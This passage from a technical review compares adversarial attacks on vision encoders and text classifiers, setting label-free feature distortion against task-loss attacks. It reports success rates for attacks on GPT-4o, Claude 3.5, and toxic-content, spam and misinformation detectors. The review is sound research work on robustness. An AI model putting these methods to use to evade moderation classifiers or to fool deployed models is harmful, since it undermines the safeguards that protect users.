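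The last of the 12 layers was the best to attack, and the middle layers were the worst. Attacking the patch tokens at layer 5 left classification accuracy at 72.6%, compared with 18.7% at layer 3 and 0.1% at layer 12. This is the opposite of the VGG-16 experiments, where attacking a middle layer transferred best. The VGG-16 attacker needed features that other networks shared, but both heads here take the last layer's output from the attacker's own encoder, so distorting that output affects them directly.

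The same attack also damages other uses of an encoder, though Pulfer and colleagues didn't compare it with task-loss attacks in these tests. It cut DINOv2 ViT-S's score for finding photographs of the same building from 82.1 to 0.6 mAP. It also cut the caption score of PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images using the SigLIP encoder, from 131.4 to 16.4. PaliGemma's accuracy on yes/no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing would get about half of those right.

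### Depth estimation resists label-free attacks

When two attacks both bring accuracy close to zero, accuracy can't show which is stronger. Depth estimation is a better test because its error can keep growing. The depth head predicts each pixel's distance from the camera, and is scored by root-mean-square error in metres, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the objectives on frozen DINO and DINOv2 encoders with linear heads. Its label-free attack maximised the L2 distance between clean and altered features, while each task-loss attack used the task's own head and correct answers. All the attacks had a budget of 8 and ran for 20 steps.

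On segmentation, the task-loss and label-free attacks were about equally strong, and both brought mIoU close to zero. On depth, the task-loss attack was far stronger. It raised DINOv2 ViT-S's error from 0.49 to 2.60, while the label-free attack raised it to 1.54, a relative efficiency of 50%. On ViT-B the relative efficiency was only 36%. Even the label-free attack used some information about the task, because the researchers aimed it at the class token for classification and at the patch tokens for segmentation and depth.

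Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, tried a different label-free objective. In a transformer, each token gathers information from the others using attention weights that add up to 1. Their attack multiplies each weight between two patches in the clean image by the corresponding weight in the altered image, and minimises the sum of these products over the last layer. Suppose a patch gives three others the weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Its products add up to 0.68 before the attack changes anything, and to 0 if the attack moves all the weight to the third patch.

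They also tested feature distance alone and a combination of the two. The printed formula for the combination adds feature distance to a total that the attack minimises. This would pull the features together, so the sign is probably a misprint.

The table combines the depth results of both studies on an indoor dataset, NYU-Depth v2. All the attacks had a budget of 8.

| Attack | ViT-S error | ViT-B error |
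|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Depth loss | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Patch-feature distance, Kowalczuk and colleagues | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| Feature distance, Silva and colleagues | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Attention | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Attention and feature distance | 1.46 | 1.34 |

None of the label-free attacks does more than half the damage of the depth-loss attack. Silva and colleagues appear to have copied the depth-loss figures from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who ran that attack for 20 steps. Silva and colleagues ran their own attacks for 250 steps, so too few steps can't explain why those attacks did less damage.

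On depth, the simpler patch-feature attack did slightly more damage than the attention attack on ViT-S and slightly less on ViT-B, so attacking attention has no clear advantage there. It helped more on segmentation, reducing mIoU on ViT-S to 0.008 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.026 for the patch-feature attack. But maximising the segmentation loss reduced mIoU to 0.010, so all three attacks nearly destroyed the segmenter's output.

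Silva and colleagues suggest that attention matters more for depth because the task depends on relations between pixels. This may explain the difference between their own attacks, but it doesn't explain why the depth loss is so much stronger.

The head may be a simpler explanation. If a linear head turns a patch's features into one number, only one direction in those features affects the predicted depth. An attack that ignores the head does not specifically target that direction, whereas an attack on the depth loss can push every patch's features along it. A classifier can be wrong in many ways, so a large change in almost any direction is likely to produce a wrong answer. Once the answer is wrong, moving the features further does not affect accuracy, but it continues to increase a depth error.

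A gap also appears on classification when the budget is smaller. Silva and colleagues attacked three ordinary transformer classifiers with a budget of 2. The classification loss succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. Feature distance did nearly as well, at 96.5% to 98.1%, but attention succeeded only 83.5% to 86.4% of the time, which makes it a poor choice for this task.

### An encoder hardened against feature distortion

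Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested whether protecting an encoder's features protects the tasks that use them. They used a defence called DeACL, which trains an encoder to give clean and adversarial images similar features without task labels. The table shows results for a DINO ViT-B/16 encoder. The first two scores are fractions, and the depth score is an error in metres.

| Task | Clean | Label-free attack | Task's own loss |
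|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classification, accuracy | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| PASCAL VOC segmentation, mIoU | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Depth, error | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

The defence greatly weakened the label-free attack but hardly affected the task-loss attacks. A task-loss attack only needs to move the features in a direction that changes the answer, and the remaining distortion was apparently enough for that. The defence was trained with a budget of 4 but tested with 8, so it may have failed partly because the test attacks were larger.

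A developer who tests an encoder only with label-free attacks could therefore badly overestimate its safety. The bound by Nern and colleagues still limits the damage to any linear head, but only if the largest possible feature distortion is small. Surviving one label-free attack doesn't prove that it is small, because another attack may find a larger distortion.

### Transfer to other encoders

In all these tests, the attacker had access to the target's encoder, so the results show how well an attack transfers between tasks but not whether it works on an unfamiliar model. Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer to other encoders separately, using 18 encoders from seven training methods. They made perturbations on each encoder and tried them on all the others, with heads for classification and segmentation. They tested each task-loss attack only on the task it was made for, so this experiment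 measures transfer between encoders, not between tasks.

At 40 dB, neither objective transferred well between encoders. The supplement to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* gives full results for 306 pairs of different encoders. On average, the target still classified 73.2% of images correctly under the classification-loss attack and 77.8% under the label-free attack. For segmentation, the target averaged 54.5 mIoU under the task-loss attack and 54.7 under the label-free attack.

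The averages combine very different results for different pairs of encoders. Perturbations from the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G, reduced the accuracy of the next largest, ViT-L, to 30.2% under the classification loss and 39.3% under the label-free attack. Perturbations from the small ViT-S left ViT-G's accuracy above 90% with either objective. Encoders trained with DINO and with MSN, another label-free method, were unusually vulnerable to each other's perturbations, and the researchers found no clear reason.

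The label-free attack also doesn't work as well on every encoder as it does on DINOv2, even when the attacker has access to the encoder. On DINOv2 ViT-B, it left only 0.2% of classifications correct, while attacking the classification loss left 4.4%. On two encoders trained with a method called I-JEPA, the label-free attack left about 25% correct, compared with about 6% for the classification loss.

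That last result is probably due more to the task-loss attack's use of predictions than to its strength. The attack pushes an image away from its predicted class, so it can accidentally correct a wrong prediction. DINOv2 ViT-B misclassified 9.5% of the clean images.

The optimisation method mattered far more than the objective. In a further test, Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on iBOT ViT-B, another encoder trained without labels, at 32 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 levels. The table shows the remaining accuracy of three other ViT-B encoders. The SIA attack divides the image into blocks and randomly transforms each one.

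| Method | Objective | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Classification loss | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| PGD | Features | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| Momentum | Classification loss | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| Momentum | Features | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | Classification loss | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |
| SIA | Features | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

The classification loss transfers better with PGD and momentum, but the label-free attack transfers slightly better to all three targets with SIA. Switching from PGD to SIA lowers accuracy by 27 to 57 percentage points, while changing the objective shifts it by at most 12.

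### Fine-tuned copies

Developers often fine-tune a public encoder (train it further) for their own task, so an attacker who has the public encoder has an earlier version of the target's. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of three encoders in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices, here in the attention layers. The table shows classification accuracy under perturbations made on the original encoders.

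| Encoder | Objective | Original | LoRA copy | Fully fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Classification loss | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| DINOv2 | Features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | Classification loss | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MAE | Features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Classification loss | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |
| MSN | Features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA gives little protection against either attack. Full fine-tuning prevents most of the damage. The classification loss then does better than the label-free attack by about ten points on MAE and nine on MSN, but both attacks largely fail on DINOv2.

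The comparison favours the task loss because the researchers fine-tuned all the copies for ImageNet classification, the same task as the attacker's head. The ranking might differ for copies fine-tuned for depth estimation or medical segmentation. The table omits the fine-tuned copies' clean accuracy, so it doesn't show exactly how much damage remained.

Attacks designed for fine-tuned targets may do better. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked video models using only the public encoder the models were built from, without knowing the final task or its data. They report that the attack was effective across 24 video tasks.

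### Choosing the error without knowing the task

An attacker who doesn't know the target's task can't name a wrong answer, because they don't know which answers exist. They can choose an image instead. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, train a generator to give any photograph the same features as a chosen "threat image", t. Its training objective is to

minimise 2 · ‖f(x') − f(t)‖ + ‖x' − x‖

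The first term brings the altered photograph's features close to those of the threat image, and the second keeps the pixel changes small. Neither term uses a label or a task head.

If the two images' features match exactly, every head on that encoder gives the same output for both, whatever its task. Ordinary feature distortion has no such guarantee. For a linear classifier, an approximate match is enough to give both images the same class, provided that the remaining distance between their features is too small to change the threat image's classification.

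Lei and colleagues tested ten small ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the generator on one dataset and attacked classifiers for the same dataset or another. Each dataset had ten classes. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the altered photograph the same label as the threat image. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Generator's training data | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL-10 classifier | Animals-10 classifier |
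|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 60.8 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Animals-10 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 97.7 |

An attacker can therefore cause a chosen error without knowing the task, at least when they have the encoder. They have less precise control than in an ordinary targeted attack, because they choose an image rather than a label and can predict the target's answer only if they can guess how it would classify that image. Inkawhich and colleagues had to query the target to find a suitable proxy class, but this method sends no queries.

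The success rates may depend on fairly large perturbations. Lei and colleagues don't state their pixel limit, and they report that removing the second term of the objective made the images visibly different. A strict limit of 8 would normally prevent that, so these results aren't comparable with the DINOv2 tests.

The attack also worked after fine-tuning, with average success between 84% and 100% on six encoders. This contrasts with Pulfer and colleagues' results on fully fine-tuned copies. Lei and colleagues say that fine-tuning hardly changed their encoders' weights, which could explain the difference. However, they don't make clear whether they trained the generator on the original encoder or the fine-tuned one.

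Transfer to other encoders was uneven, even though all were ResNet-18s trained on the same data. The generators' average success rates on encoders they were not trained on ranged from 56% to 81%. A generator trained on SwAV had a 93.3% success rate on SimCLR but only 3.6% on VIbCReg.

Lei and colleagues tested only classification and image retrieval, which both use one set of features for the whole image. Making a segmenter produce a chosen wrong output would be harder, because the attacker would also have to control which patches resemble which parts of the threat image.

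## Surrogates trained on several tasks or on finer labels

A label-free attack drops the task loss altogether. A less drastic remedy is to keep the loss but compute it over several tasks or with more informative labels. If a single task's loss transfers badly only because the task uses few of the encoder's features, this should fix most of the problem. Unlike feature distortion, it would also push the features in directions known to cause errors.

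### MT-AdvCLIP

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, studied how attacks transfer between CLIP and two models built from it, the detector DenseCLIP and the segmenter ZegCLIP. CLIP's task was retrieval, choosing the caption that matches a photograph. The researchers call detection and segmentation fine-grained tasks because they depend on local detail, and they call retrieval coarse-grained.

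The paper's abstract states that perturbations from fine-grained tasks often transfer better than those from coarse-grained tasks, but the main results suggest the opposite. The table shows the scores on COCO photographs with a budget of 8. The retrieval score is the percentage of images for which CLIP ranks a correct caption first.

| Attack | DenseCLIP detection, mAP | CLIP retrieval |
|---|---|---|
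| None | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| PGD on CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| PGD on DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| PGD on both losses together | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Dispersion amplification | 0.02 | 42.3 |
| SGA, an attack designed for CLIP | 18.8 | 0.04 |
| MT-AdvCLIP | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Maximising the detection loss lowered CLIP's retrieval score by 9%, while attacking CLIP lowered the detector's score by 15%. Neither attack transferred well, though the one on CLIP, whose task is coarser-grained, transferred slightly better.

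MT-AdvCLIP, the researchers' own method, splits the budget between the two models:

1. Maximise the detector's loss, moving each pixel by at most 6.
2. Starting from the result, move each pixel by up to 2 more, to make CLIP's probabilities for the candidate captions differ as much as possible from those for the clean image.

The published equations apply two output-level losses one after the other. They contain no distance between features, although the abstract describes this as a "task-aware feature aggregation loss".

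The order of the steps matters because the larger detection step largely overwrites the small CLIP step if it comes second. Retrieval fell by only 14.5% in that order, but by 99.4% when the CLIP step came second. A budget of 2 is enough to disrupt retrieval, whereas detection needs more.

Liu and colleagues report a gain of over 39% in average success but don't name the baseline. MT-AdvCLIP removed 78.8% of the detection score and 99.5% of the retrieval score, an average of 89.15%. The baseline is probably maximising both losses together, which averages 50% in their test of the order (100% on detection and 0% on retrieval), about 39 percentage points lower. But their main table gives the same baseline 15.7% on retrieval, which reduces the gain to 31 points. SGA averages 60.8% without access to the detector.

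MT-AdvCLIP computes its gradients on the two models it attacks. Its results show that one small perturbation can work for two white-box attacks, but the paper doesn't test whether training on two tasks helps against a third.

The table's label-free baseline, dispersion amplification, increases the spread of the features. It destroyed the detector's score, which suggests that Liu and colleagues ran it on DenseCLIP. But it harmed CLIP no more than the detection loss did, so removing the task loss didn't help. The more likely obstacle to transfer is that fine-tuning had changed DenseCLIP's encoder. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, full fine-tuning also blocked most of the damage from both kinds of attack.

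### Detection and segmentation losses compared

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* better tests whether finer tasks transfer well, because it attacks several detectors and instance segmenters with similar encoders. An instance segmenter outlines each object as well as locating it. All models were fine-tuned for street scenes, and the attacks ran for 40 steps with a budget of 16.

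The next table shows the share of its clean mAP that a target kept under attack, calculated from the published scores. Each figure is an average over eight surrogate-target pairs. In every pair, one model has a ResNet-50 encoder and the other a ResNet-101, so no surrogate shares its target's encoder.

| Surrogate's task | Detectors | Instance segmenters |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 16% | 15% |
| Instance segmentation | 39% | 15% |

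The detection losses hurt segmenters as much as other segmenters' losses did, even though each came from a single task. The segmentation losses were much weaker against detectors. Similarly, on DINOv2, the classification loss damaged segmentation more than the segmentation loss damaged classification.

The paper describes the attack's loss as the sum of a classification term and a location term. If the researchers used the same sum for the segmenters, the attack did not use the outlines, and the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of finer supervision. They didn't run a label-free attack.

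### The deep-level label hypothesis

In *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose that some labels are "deep-level", meaning that the answers to several other questions follow from them. In their example, the target model predicts from a picture of a bird or cat whether the animal is a mammal, whether it can fly and how many legs it has. An attacker trains a surrogate to tell birds from cats. If a perturbation makes the surrogate classify a cat as a bird, all three of the target's predictions should change too.

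With two classes, a linear head can use only one direction in the features, the same number as for the question about mammals. The argument relies on the hope that this one direction matters for all three questions, rather than on attacking more directions.

With more species, the loss can depend on more feature directions. A linear head for 200 species allows up to 199, which could include the ones that other questions use. However, an attack on such fine labels can also succeed without affecting the other tasks. Suppose the surrogate gives a picture of a sparrow a probability of 0.7 for "sparrow", 0.25 for "robin" and 0.05 for "cat". The loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the push towards "robin" has five times the weight of the push towards "cat". But a robin also flies, has two legs and isn't a mammal, so mistaking the sparrow for a robin changes none of the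 three answers. If the surrogate had a single class for birds, the attack would have to move towards "cat". Coarser labels can therefore steer the attack towards errors that matter more for other tasks, even though the loss depends on fewer features.

Another gap in the hypothesis is that two models may use different evidence, even though a real cat's species determines how many legs it has. One may recognise the cat by its ears while the other counts its legs. A small change in the pixels could then fool the first model without affecting the second.

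Soft labels also enrich supervision without adding classes. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) trains a surrogate to match the probabilities from another classifier, called the teacher, instead of a single correct label. For the sparrow, the surrogate would also learn that the image looks more like a robin than a cat. The paper reports better transfer even with only one teacher. The surrogate and target share a task, so the result supports using richer labels but doesn't show that they improve transfer between tasks.

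### Cluster labels for text

The birds and cats are only an illustration. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on text, with an attack called CEMA:

1. Send 100 texts to the target and record its answers for every task.
2. Turn each text and its answers into one long vector, using a public language model.
3. Sort the vectors into two clusters and use the cluster numbers as labels.
4. Train a surrogate to predict a text's cluster.
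5. Use three existing text attacks to change words or characters until the surrogate's answer changes.
6. Choose the altered text that fools the most surrogates, after training several on different parts of the data.

The two cluster labels are coarser than the targets' labels, which cover at least five sentiments or emotions. Some targets also translate the texts. The clusters do not necessarily capture a property that determines all these outputs.

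CEMA changed 60% to 81% of the answers, 68% on average, in eight tests on ordinary classifiers. It needs 100 queries in total, while the baselines used thousands. It also produced the worst translations in three of four tests on open translation models. It was weakest on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two language models from 2024, where it changed 32% to 39% of the classifications. Randomly deleting the last letter of many words changed 14% to 18%.

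Much of the success comes from using three text attacks. With only one, the average success rate on the ordinary classifiers falls from 68% to 37%, below the 41% for SememePSO, a word-replacement attack that queries the target directly. The tests include neither a label-free feature attack nor a surrogate trained on ordinary task labels, so they don't isolate the benefit of deep-level labels.

In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) present a related attack, TDOA. They argue that changing a text's coarse label from "positive" to "negative" should also change a finer label such as "joy". TDOA trains its surrogate on three clusters and pushes each text towards the cluster furthest from it in meaning. This avoids the problem in the sparrow example, where the attack only moves the input to a nearby class.

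TDOA compares its cluster-trained surrogate with more ordinary ones. Against classifiers that can assign several emotions to one text, replacing it with another emotion classifier trained on the target's dataset lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points. Against GPT models, replacing it with Claude lowered the rate by 23 points. These results favour coarse labels, but the cluster-trained surrogate had also learned from the target's answers to 50 texts, which could explain part of its advantage.

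Finer labels had opposite effects on the two attacks. Going from two clusters to four lowered both of CEMA's reported average success rates by about 12 points but raised TDOA's success on language models from 38% to 50%. With more clusters, TDOA can select a more distant one, but it also changes the text more. Average similarity to the original fell from 0.976 to 0.947, so some of the gain may come from larger changes rather than better labels.

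### CT-GAT

*CT-GAT* draws on two tasks, hate speech detection and sentiment analysis, without training a new surrogate for each target. Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023) collected original texts from six datasets for these tasks, along with altered versions from many different attacks that had already fooled classifiers. They then trained BART, a language model that rewrites text, to turn the originals into the altered versions.

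The trained generator needs no gradients, labels or surrogate when it attacks. It writes several versions of a text and queries the target with them until the target's answer changes. Lv and colleagues tested it on classifiers for ten datasets covering misinformation, disinformation, toxic content, spam and sensitive information. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on five of these datasets.

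| Attack | Fake reviews (CGFake) | Toxic posts (Jigsaw) | Satirical news (SATNews) | Sensitive information (FAS) | Spam (Enron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 94.6 | 40.4 | 30.6 | 92.4 | 1.4 |
| ROCKET | 97.2 | 64.2 | 4.4 | 82.0 | 6.5 |
| CT-GAT | 99.2 | 75.2 | 39.0 | 86.8 | 4.2 |

CT-GAT was the strongest attack on seven of the ten datasets and averaged 57%, compared with 48% for both BERT-Attack and ROCKET. Some targets performed tasks absent from CT-GAT's training data, so patterns learned from hate speech and sentiment carry over to other tasks.

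It is less clear whether the mixture of tasks caused this. In a separate test on three sets of toxic posts, Lv and colleagues used different amounts of data to train a version that changes whole words.

| Training data | Jigsaw | Founta | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hate speech dataset | 62.0 | 93.7 | 85.5 |
| Three hate speech datasets | 70.5 | 94.8 | 46.8 |
| Three hate speech and three sentiment datasets | 73.8 | 95.8 | 52.0 |

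Adding sentiment data to the three hate speech datasets raised attack success by one to five points, but it doubled the number of datasets. On the tweets, training on a single dataset worked far better than training on all six. The six-dataset generator scored 67.0% on Jigsaw in the main comparison and 73.8% here. These appear to be the same generator, so the smaller gains may not be meaningful.

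CT-GAT also did much worse than CEMA in CEMA's own tests on ordinary classifiers, averaging a 30% success rate. CEMA learned from the target's answers, which may be more useful than examples from other tasks. None of these text experiments compares a richer loss with label-free feature distortion.

### Attention maps from three tasks

The Cross-Task Attack (CTA) of Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024) combines several image tasks and includes a label-free baseline. It is based on the idea that models for different tasks rely on different parts of an image. An attack on a classifier might therefore shift attention away from the regions that matter for classification and onto regions that a detector uses.

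They measure attention with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that raise a model's score for a class. The attack has three stages:

1. Compute heat maps for the clean image with a ResNet-50 classifier, an SSD detector and a U-Net segmenter.
2. Average the three maps and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Subtract it from 1 to get a map of the regions that the models ignore.
3. Train a generator to alter images so that the classifier's heat map matches the map of ignored regions.

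If the rescaled average is 0.9 on a cow and 0.1 on the grass, the generator is trained to bring attention to 0.1 on the cow and 0.9 on the grass. Training needs no true labels, because the ready-made models supply the maps, but it does need a working model for each task, and Grad-CAM depends on those models' class scores.

The targets included two detectors and two segmenters that the attacker hadn't used. The table shows mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmenters, both with a budget of 16. S²I-FGSM maximises a classifier's loss while randomly altering the image's frequencies. The combined attack adds other random transformations, including resizing and shifting.

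| Target | No attack | Dispersion reduction | S²I-FGSM | Combined classification attack | CTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 59.4 | 38.0 | 33.1 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 51.2 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepLabv3 | 76.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| FCN | 70.3 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 29.5 | 22.7 |

CTA did the most damage to all four targets. But both single-task classification attacks beat the label-free attack on every target, which contradicts the paper's claim that such attacks don't work on other visual tasks. Adding transformations to the classification attack helped about as much as, or more than, switching from the combined attack to CTA.

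The label-free baseline may be unusually weak here. With VGG-16 and the same budget, Lu and colleagues' version of dispersion reduction reduced five detectors' average mAP to 9.8, far below the 38.0 and 30.9 in this test, though the models and images differ.

CTA's advantage depends on the budget. At a budget of 10, it beat the combined classification attack by 6.6 points on YOLOv3, but only 0.3 on Faster R-CNN and 0.5 on DeepLabv3. It did better against adversarially trained models. At a budget of 16, an adversarially trained FCN scored 24.1 mIoU under CTA and 43.2 under the combined attack.

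Zeng and colleagues didn't test a version of CTA that uses only the classifier's heat map, so it's unclear whether the improvement comes from using three tasks, attacking attention or training a generator.

### Using known tasks to attack a hidden one

An attacker can also use other tasks to find features that those tasks don't need. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, imagine a door camera that identifies people but also secretly estimates their age or gender. The attacker has access to the shared encoder and the identification head, and wants to make the age or gender estimate wrong without being refused entry.

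The attack relies on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while training on others:

1. Make a copy of the encoder and train it further on the known tasks only, so that it forgets the hidden one.
2. Run the clean image through the copy and record its features.
3. Change the pixels until the original encoder produces those features.

A stronger version moves the features further in the same direction. If the original features are (2, 3) and the copy's are (2, 1), the attacker can aim for (2, −1). A penalty on the known tasks' losses keeps their answers correct.

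Zhe and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces and clothes, using a ResNet-18 encoder with a linear head for each attribute, such as smiling or sleeve length. The baselines were NRDM, dispersion reduction and attacks on the known tasks' losses, all with access to the same encoder. They report that their attack did at least 20% more damage to the hidden tasks than existing attacks that don't use the target's head, and had only a limited effect on the known tasks.

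This is evidence that supervision from other tasks can improve a feature attack and need not replace it. But further training can also change features that no task uses, and the attacker cannot check whether the hidden task has failed. They can only measure the damage to the known tasks and choose the strongest settings that keep it below a set limit.
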